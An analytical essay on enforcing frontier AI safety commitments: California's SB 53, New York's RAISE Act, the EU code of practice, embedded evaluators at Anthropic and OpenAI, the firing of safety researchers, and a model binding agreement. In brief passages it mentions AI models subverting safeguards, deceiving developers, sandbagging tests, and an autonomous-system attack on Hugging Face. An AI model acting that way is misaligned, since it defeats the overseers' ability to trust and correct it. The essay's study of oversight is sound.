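Suppose two developers, A and B, both have safeguards that an expert would rate 8 out of 10, and each has a policy that lets it lower them to its rival's level. If they could see each other's safeguards clearly, both would stay at 8. But suppose each underestimates the other by one point. A rates B at 7 and lowers its own safeguards to 7. B then rates A at 6 and lowers its own to 6. A moves to 5 and B to 4. Two rounds later, A is at 1 and B has no safeguards, though neither has broken its policy.

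A rule like OpenAI's can prevent this decline if the margin it requires is at least as large as the companies' error in rating each other. If companies A and B are both at 8 and each must stay at least one point above its estimate of the other, an error of one point does no harm, because A rates B at 7 and has to remain at 8. But if they underestimate each other by two points, A rates B at 6 and may drop to 7, and the decline begins again. A careless third company could also pull both companies down, because each could cite it when lowering its own standards.

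A matching clause, under which a company keeps strong safeguards as long as its rival does, can have the opposite effect. Each pair of numbers in the table below shows the yearly benefit to company A and then to company B, counting profit and the value each places on avoiding a disaster.

| | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A has strong safeguards | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
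| A has weak safeguards | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A promises strong safeguards whatever happens, B does better with weak ones, because it gets 5 instead of 4. If A promises to match B, B gets 4 with strong safeguards and 2 with weak ones, so it keeps the strong ones. This works only if A has more than a one in three chance of noticing when B cheats. If the chance is one in two, B gets an average of 3.5 by cheating, which is less than the 4 it gets by staying honest, but if the chance is one in five, the average rises to 4.4 and B cheats.

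The starting point also matters, because if both companies begin with weak safeguards and each waits for the other to improve, both stay at 2. Anthropic's promise to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost helps here, because a single rival can trigger it by going first. Its promise to delay development until it matches its rivals is harder to trigger, because that requires strong evidence that all the relevant rivals are careful.

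Such evidence is difficult to get. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

The new policy also lets Anthropic continue when secrecy keeps it from knowing how its rivals compare. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to conclude that a rival lacked equivalent safeguards before it could lower its own, so the stricter standard applied if it did not know. Version 3.4 requires it to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its rivals are careful.

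## Who can check and enforce an AI company's safety commitments today

For years, only an AI company itself could in practice enforce its safety framework. California's attorney general can now seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its framework, and the European Commission has stronger powers over models sold in Europe. Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to admit some. These evaluators can see much more than a regulator normally does, but they cannot order a company to do anything.

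### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because they must comply with the framework, a company that promises to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, then releases one untested, has broken state law as well as its own policy.

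The company still decides how much to promise. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an early draft of the bill required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The final law requires them only to describe how they approach a list of subjects. Legislators also dropped a provision that would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030.

California relies mainly on what companies send it. Large developers give the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and all frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Members of the public can report incidents too, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation.

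An early accusation under SB 53 depended on how the company had worded its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, so the group argued that its framework required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

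A judge may hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a framework is not a contract. Unlike Politico's journalists, who took their dispute to an arbitrator, The Midas Project had no right to arbitration. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a large developer's failure to follow its own framework among the violations. Developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and every three months large developers will have to send a new state office a summary of risks from internal use. The office can write further reporting rules.

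The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is a separate category, as is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer could argue that it need not report a similar attack if nobody was hurt and the damage was modest.

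### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", regardless of their own policies or promises. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

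A signatory must write a framework, give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it, and hold back any model whose risks it has not found acceptable. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
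| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | European Commission |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year could owe the EU $600 million. New York's $3 million penalty equals about 80 minutes of that revenue, so if releasing a model early were worth $50 million, the penalty would not deter the developer even if it were certain. However, one release might involve several violations, and a public case brought by an attorney general would also hurt the company's reputation. New York's original bill would have been a stronger deterrent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*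 reports that the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million before the governor and legislators agreed to cut them.

The American laws may be more useful to outsiders than the European one in one respect. California requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, while the comparable EU rules have them send disclosures directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A watchdog group can compare a public report with a public framework, which is how the Midas Project found its case.

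### Changing a framework before it binds

California law allows a large developer to weaken its framework. If the change is a "material modification", a term the law does not define, the developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer does not need anyone's approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

Suppose a framework bars a company from releasing any model that outsiders have not tested. On 1 March the company deletes that rule, on 2 March it releases an untested model, and on 31 March it publishes the new framework with a paragraph about competition. The company would argue that it complied with the framework in force on the day of the release. The attorney general could reply that an unpublished framework does not count, because the law requires the company to both publish its framework and follow it. The company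 could avoid this dispute by publishing the change on 1 March. East Coast dockworkers, by contrast, get notice before a terminal buys anything.

A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the enforceable document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. So removing the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy two months later did not necessarily change the framework that California enforces. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could apply to either document, but openly withdrawing a promise is not a false statement.

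New York borrowed California's language on frameworks. New York's new office might improve on that language by requiring advance notice of changes to a framework, which its power to add "reporting or publication requirements" could arguably cover. The office would probably need new legislation to approve or reject those changes.

A company achieves less by weakening its safety framework in Europe, because it still has a duty to reduce systemic risks and the Commission could decide that the new framework is inadequate. A company that has signed the code must also record how and why it changed the framework and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. It is unclear how strictly the Commission will enforce the duty, since it has been able to impose fines only since August.

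The federal government has tried to get rid of state AI laws. Congress considered but did not pass a moratorium on them in 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it. The order did not stop Governor Kathy Hochul from signing the final version of New York's act three months later, but it may make state officials more cautious about bringing a first case.

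### METR at Anthropic

A regulator that relies on company reports may never learn what they omit. As a remedy, Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools.

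Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's first assessment under the arrangement, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over eleven weeks, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

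*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can remove non-public information from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible concern for a report on AI R&D acceleration. Readers can see METR's conclusions but have to take much of the reasoning on trust, though METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

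Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

METR's November reports, published after Gyges wrote, weaken part of his case. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it publicly disagreed with the company about whether its July models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. METR also reports that one of its employees had earlier spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. These are signs of a useful evaluator, but Gyges is right that Anthropic can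 remove it, because METR is there by invitation. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners over a report it dislikes, because a statute put them there.

Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. An evaluator with that much at stake has a clear reason to please its client. Anthropic warns against financial dependence in its criteria for independence, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company considers pooled or government funding a better system.

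### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. But the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives four organisations narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The other two organisations have published detailed terms.

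| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside OpenAI | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch problems such as deception |
| What OpenAI may redact | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
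| Further limit on publishing | What staff say in conversation needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Refused confirmations and the effect of redactions | Refused requests for access and the effect of restrictions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see anything beyond what the agreement lists. OpenAI pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will learn nothing directly about the models that only OpenAI's employees use, which may be the company's most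 capable.

The rule on conversations could hide important facts. For example, if an engineer told Apollo over lunch that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other proof, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

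Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators must also involve OpenAI if they want a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time, and that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but considers the programme a retreat from Altman's promise.

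The terms are still better than those OpenAI used a year earlier. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. They also made their own terms confidential, so a tester might not have been free to explain what it had agreed to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the new right to describe its conditions and limitations essential to the deal. OpenAI can still ask for a delay before publication, which matters when a model may be obsolete within months.

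An evaluator also needs a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies rarely make structured claims about safety that anyone could verify or falsify. Apollo's assignment partly meets this objection because it includes the claim that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". One clear counterexample would disprove that claim, but proving it is far harder, especially for six people with four months and selected records.

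Embedded evaluators raise the chance of detecting a breach, but they cannot penalise the company. They are most likely to change its behaviour if a regulator, investor or customer acts on what they publish.

### Staff who report concerns

Employees can often see information that an evaluator has to request. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered" employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but does not have to prove it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who wins a case can recover legal fees, which makes it easier to find a lawyer.

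The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a problem may not be covered. It also applies only to reports made to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, which excludes reports to outside evaluators and journalists.

The second limit became important on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

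The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Nobody outside the company can yet tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company policy forbids. If the researchers did pass information to METR, SB 53's anti-retaliation rule would not clearly protect them, even if the information revealed a serious danger. The rule would have protected them more clearly if they had taken the information to the attorney general.

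The dismissals may also weaken the evaluation programme that OpenAI announced five weeks later, because an employee deciding whether to speak frankly to an Apollo evaluator will probably remember them. A union could have challenged the firings before an arbitrator, as the guild at The Washington Post did for Karen Attiah. Without one, the researchers would have to sue or persuade a public authority to act.

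### Boards, shareholders and insurers

Unlike these outsiders, a board can remove the chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not use it against the people the company depended on. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has authority to halt a release, under commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025.

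The risk of a shareholder lawsuit gives Anthropic a reason to describe its safeguards accurately, but not to strengthen them. Investors may also prefer a faster release to a safer one.

Insurers could in principle require audits before they cover an AI developer, as they require sprinklers in a warehouse. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from corporate policies.

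### Amodei's proposed law and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes a federal law that would give outsiders much more power. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block training it judged too dangerous. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

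Such a law would stop Anthropic from turning evaluators away, and it would bind rivals that never signed a pledge. It would also avoid the antitrust risk of companies agreeing among themselves to slow down.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was asking for rules that would protect it from competition. The charge has some merit. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million but only 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. A waiting period that applied equally to everyone could also help the leaders stay ahead.

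But the plan would restrict Anthropic too. The company furthest ahead would lose most by waiting, because it gains most from using its newest model to build the next one. Legislators could also exempt smaller companies, as California and New York do for those with less than $500 million in revenue.

The power to block training is harder to protect from misuse. An administration with authority over training runs could threaten to withhold permission in a dispute like the one over Anthropic's military terms, even if the model was safe. The law would therefore need to define dangerous training narrowly and let developers appeal quickly to a court. Otherwise, developers could end up bargaining with the government over matters unrelated to safety.

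## A safety commitment rewritten as an enforceable agreement

Many AI safety frameworks contain some version of the promise "we will not deploy a model above threshold X until safeguard Y is in place". *Model Contract Language, Job Protection, and Reskilling*, a course for airline workers by Bonomo, Pitta and Pitta, suggests five questions to ask about any contract clause. What triggers it? When must the employer act? What must the employer provide or avoid? Who decides whether the employer has complied? What is the remedy if the employer has not?

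The plain promise states only what the company must avoid. The company picks the test for X, judges whether Y is in place, and owes nobody anything if it is wrong. It can also delete the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, concludes that in Anthropic's policy "the central principle is trust".

### The agreement, clause by clause

Suppose a developer called Larch has made this promise about models that can carry out cyberattacks. The table shows the promise rewritten as an agreement with a counterparty, with a rating of how well earlier cases support each clause.

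| Clause | Text | Earlier case and strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model is covered if it completes at least 20 of 100 secret simulated attacks without human help. Larch may not deploy a covered model until its filter blocks 95% of attack requests in the auditor's test. | The actors' rule on extras, which a union can check by counting. Moderate, because people are easier to count than capabilities. |
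| Notice | Larch sends its test results 45 days before deploying any new model. | Politico, which lost in arbitration after skipping notice. Strong. |
| Access | The counterparty's checker can read test logs and deployment records at any time, but not change them. | Dock clerks' view of terminal software. Weak, with no published results. |
| Auditor | Both sides choose the auditor. If they cannot agree, they draw a name from a list fixed at signing. | The Bangladesh Accord's jointly governed inspectors. Strong. |
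| Waiting | If the counterparty objects, the model waits for a ruling. Larch withdraws it if it is already in use. | German works councils. Strong, because courts order employers to stop. |
| Deadline | An arbitrator rules within 30 days of the objection. | The East Coast port contract. Moderate, because no technology ruling is public. |
| Penalty | Larch owes twice the model's revenue from the first day of a breach, or $500,000 a day if that is more. | Back pay at The Washington Post, which grew with delay. Weak, because it followed one worker's loss and not the employer's gain. |
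| No waiver | A breach that nobody objects to changes no term. | The port contract. Weak, because no public ruling has tested it. |
| Successors | Anyone who acquires Larch, the model or the right to run it must accept these terms and pass them on. | The port contract's rule on equipment sales. Weak, for the same reason. |
| Amendment | Any change needs both signatures and takes effect 30 days after publication. | US union contracts. Strong, because West Coast employers had to pay for changes. |

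"Deploy" here means giving the model to anyone outside the team that tests it, including other staff and Larch's own AI agents. Without that definition, Larch could use a dangerous model internally for months and still keep its word.

The notice clause covers every new model because otherwise Larch alone would decide which models the counterparty hears about. Bonomo and colleagues would require notice earlier, when an employer first asks suppliers for proposals. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be notice before a large training run. That would give the counterparty more influence but also reveal more of the developer's plans.

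Thirty days is slow compared with arbitration at the ports. In an expedited case under USMX's contract, the arbitrator must open a hearing within 24 hours of receiving notice and give a short ruling when the hearing ends. Larch's auditor would need longer than that to run tests. The port contract also requires the loser of a dispute over which work belongs to the union to obey the ruling while challenging it in court. Larch's agreement would need a similar rule, or an appeal could make the deadline meaningless.

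The successor clause adapts a port rule on chassis, the wheeled frames that carry containers by road. A carrier that sells its chassis must require the buyer to keep using the union's members for repairs until September 2030, and to impose the same duty on any later buyer. The buyer also consents in advance to a court order enforcing the duty. Larch could attach similar terms to a sale of model weights, but those terms would not bind someone who stole a copy.

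The penalty clause is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. US courts often refuse to enforce a contractual payment meant to punish a breach rather than to estimate the loss. Larch's counterparty could argue that the public harm from an unsafe release is real but hard to measure, and that revenue is a reasonable substitute. A court might disagree, so the penalty would be safer in a statute than in a contract.

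### A dispute over a ten-minute limit

Suppose a state attorney general has signed the agreement as the counterparty. Larch plans to launch a model on 15 April 2027 and expects it to earn $2 million a day. On 1 March, Larch sends notice that the model completed 18 of the 100 simulated attacks, just below the trigger.

On 22 March the attorney general's checker reads the logs and finds that Larch stopped every attempt after ten minutes. The attorney general objects, and Larch correctly replies that the agreement sets no time limit. The auditor reruns the test, allowing eight hours for each attack, and the model completes 31 of them. The arbitrator rules that the clause concerns what the model can do, which a ten-minute test does not measure.

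| Date in 2027 | Under the agreement | Under the plain promise |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | The model waits | Larch launches the model |
| 21 April | The arbitrator rules that the model is covered and that its filter, which blocks 88% of attack requests, is too weak | Nobody outside Larch knows about the ten-minute limit |
| 21 May | Larch launches the model with a filter that blocks 96% | The model has earned $72 million with the weaker filter |

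If users made 1,000 attack requests a day, about 4,300 would have got past the weaker filter by 21 May. Larch could still claim it had kept the plain promise, because its own test gave a score of 18. If the promise were part of the framework that California enforces, the state could seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is half a day's revenue for Larch, but it would first have to find out about the ten-minute limit.

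Larch could also break the agreement by launching on 15 April anyway. If it kept the model running until 21 May, it would owe a penalty of $144 million. With an even chance of getting caught, its expected penalty would be $72 million, the same as its revenue, and it would still have to pay for the computing. But the clause doesn't account for later revenue from customers who signed up early and could stay for years.

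The attorney general might also be wrong. If the auditor's rerun had also given 18, the ruling would have cleared the model six days after its planned launch, postponing $12 million in revenue. An objection by 16 March would not have delayed the launch, because the ruling would have been due by launch day. The agreement could therefore require objections within 15 days of notice, unless Larch has withheld something.

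A company can afford the waiting clause only because the ruling has a deadline. If the ruling had taken 464 days, roughly as long as Politico's, Larch would have postponed $880 million in revenue even though its model was safe. No sensible company would sign on those terms.

### Who could sign as the other side

Dockworkers can refuse to unload a ship, but the public has nothing comparable to withhold from an AI company. The dockworkers' union can also pressure its employers' rivals by refusing to work for carriers and employers that have not signed USMX's contract. An AI agreement would need a counterparty with some of this power.

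| Candidate | What it could withhold | Whether it could see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Government | An approval the company needs | Only with inspection rights |
| Large customers | Payment | Partly, in the products they use |
| Insurers | Cover | Only if the policy requires audits |
| Investors and lenders | Capital | Mostly through what the company discloses |
| Staff | Labour | Often directly |
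| Rival companies | Cooperation | Rarely |

The best candidate to enforce such an agreement is a government that controls something the company needs, as California did when OpenAI wanted to restructure in 2025 and the state's attorney general could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI accepted in return for no objection. The memorandum can end only with the written consent of both sides, and a named court hears disputes. OpenAI must give 21 days' written notice before its nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change of control, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review them.

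This agreement is much closer to a union contract than a safety framework is. But the 21-day notice covers corporate changes, not new models, and the memorandum sets no penalty and no deadline for a ruling. The attorney general also had more leverage before the restructuring than after it, the reverse of the government's position in Vernon's example of the mine. The main leverage left is the threat of a lawsuit. Delaware's attorney general, who reached a parallel settlement with OpenAI, told Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit".

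The arrangement has had some effect. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. The group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI has not published how it defines the "safety and security" decisions that the committee can block, so outsiders do not know how far the committee's power extends.

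The federal government has more expertise than a state but may not want the limit, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let a federal centre test their models before release. Testing gives the government information, but to act as a full counterparty it would also need the right to delay a model's release.

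Large customers could write the limit into their purchase contracts. If 200 hospitals each spent $1 million a year with Larch, they could threaten $200 million of its annual revenue. But a hospital mainly wants a good model at a low price, and most victims of a cyberattack would not be Larch's customers. The brands in the Bangladesh Accord were customers too, but unions could hold them to the agreement. Customers can also be too close to the company. Not For Private Gain points out that two of OpenAI's new directors run companies that are significant customers.

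An insurer has a more direct interest in preventing losses, but only up to the limit of its policy. If it covers Larch for $500 million, a disaster that costs $50 billion is no worse for the insurer than one that costs $500 million. Lenders could more simply write loan terms that raise Larch's interest rate after a breach. On a $10 billion loan, an increase of one percentage point would cost Larch $100 million a year. Shareholders are less suitable, because they may profit from an early launch. California's memorandum requires OpenAI's company board to ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

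Staff are the closest equivalent to a union, since they can see breaches and are hard to replace. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to back tools for slowing automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one of them, OpenAI's Leo Gao, as writing that "we must coordinate to slow down". But a letter to the government gives its signatories no rights against their employer. If they formed a union, the company could probably refuse to bargain over when it releases a model, because US law requires bargaining only over pay, hours and working conditions.

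A company could give its staff leverage without a union. Many researchers stay partly because they would lose shares by leaving early. Larch could promise that those shares become theirs immediately if an arbitrator finds a breach of the agreement. If 500 researchers each had $2 million in such shares, that finding would release $1 billion, and all 500 could quit without losing their shares. Some would have a financial reason to allege breaches, so Larch would have to withhold the shares until the arbitrator found one.

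Rival companies could interpret the evidence best, but they face the greatest legal risk. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that features such as verification and consequences for defectors make a joint pause work but also help prove an illegal agreement. He considers it more defensible for each company to sign separately with a shared auditor, though the risk remains if one company's failed test stops another's model. Larch's agreement largely avoids this problem because Larch's duty to wait depends only on its own model.

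On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, including Amodei's remark that certain safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. These are only allegations, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Still, a company's lawyers will notice that plaintiffs have used a remark about needing permission as evidence of an illegal agreement.

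### Uncertain thresholds and secret evidence

Nobody knows the exact score at which a model becomes dangerous, so any fixed threshold will sometimes be wrong. Larch's agreement limits the harm from such mistakes. If the threshold is too low, Larch must install a filter it might not have needed, but the model is not banned. The two sides can also update the test each year, and the old one stays in force if they fail to agree.

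Leaving the standard open also has drawbacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, because the company intended to add them before any model reached that level. By September 2026 OpenAI had designated its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities without updating the framework, Not For Private Gain reports. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework and slow its training until then, but it was already choosing Astra's safeguards as it went.

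The objection is stronger for biological weapons. A test on a simulated network can show whether an attack succeeds, but Anthropic's biological tests were rarely conclusive. For these risks, an agreement might have to set a cautious threshold and let the auditor clear a model on other evidence. A company could also train a model, deliberately or not, to do worse on the test than it would in use. Keeping the test secret and letting the auditor change the tasks would help but wouldn't rule this out.

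The need for secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish evidence than not to show it to an auditor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, drew on a version of the report with five passages that the public could not read, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the Larch dispute, the public would need to know only that the model completed 31 attacks and that the filter blocked 88% of requests. Neither number would help a rival build a model. But every person with access to the records adds some risk of a leak, which is a reason to let the checker read them only on Larch's premises.

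### Whether binding terms shrink the promise

Companies appear to promise less when someone can enforce what they write. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's law and the European code. Not For Private Gain found that it leaves out several commitments in the older Preparedness Framework, including the commitment to stop further development at critical capability levels. In the older document OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators, while in the newer one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

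Covering fewer safeguards is a real drawback, but a smaller promise can still protect more people if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a voluntary policy lists three equally useful safeguards, and the company has a 20% chance of maintaining each one under pressure. On average, it will maintain 0.6 safeguards. If a binding agreement covers only one of them but has a 90% chance of compliance, the average is 0.9. The voluntary policy would do better if the chance of maintaining each safeguard were above 30%.

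Larch could sign the agreement as a minimum and also keep its wider ambitions in a voluntary policy. The public might confuse the two, so each document should state plainly who can enforce it.

### Whether one bound company falls behind

Larch launched 36 days late, slightly less than the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed training its next model in 2026. A leading company can probably absorb one such delay. If four models a year were each this late, the delays would total 144 days, and customers might leave. Larch could avoid most of this delay by building a good filter before it sends notice, which the agreement is meant to encourage.

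Amodei argues that careful companies also benefit. He asks recruits who came because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and his claim is most plausible for practices that rivals can copy easily.

The objection holds for safeguards that would take years to build or that no company can build yet, such as security against the most capable governments. A binding agreement could include an escape clause for these, but an arbitrator, not the company, should decide whether a rival's conduct justifies using it.

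### What one company can adopt alone

Larch could add several of these terms to its policy now. It could publish the trigger and the 95% standard, give 45 days' notice of every model, and open its logs to an evaluator. It could also wait 30 days after publishing any policy change before it takes effect, which would stop it from weakening a rule the day before a release. These steps require neither a law nor cooperation from rivals, but Larch could reverse them all after a month.

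To give up that power, Larch needs a counterparty, but it doesn't have to be a rival. The jointly chosen auditor, the waiting rule, the arbitrator's deadline, the penalty and the need for two signatures all depend on someone outside the company having rights against it. If no government or customer would sign, Larch could create such a party. It could place $150 million, enough to cover the $144 million penalty in the April dispute, in an irrevocable trust. The trust's independent trustees could take Larch to arbitration and give the money to charity if Larch lost. To stay independent of Larch, the trustees would need a guaranteed budget and the right to choose their own successors.

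Larch cannot use a contract to bind a developer that refuses to sign one. Setting a single threshold for the whole industry requires either a statute or an agreement among rivals, which carries legal risk.

Current proposals would supply only some of the missing terms. The White House was considering whether to give its September accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but the accord leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. To make the evaluator as independent as the ports' auditor, a legislature would also have to give someone other than the developer a say in the choice.
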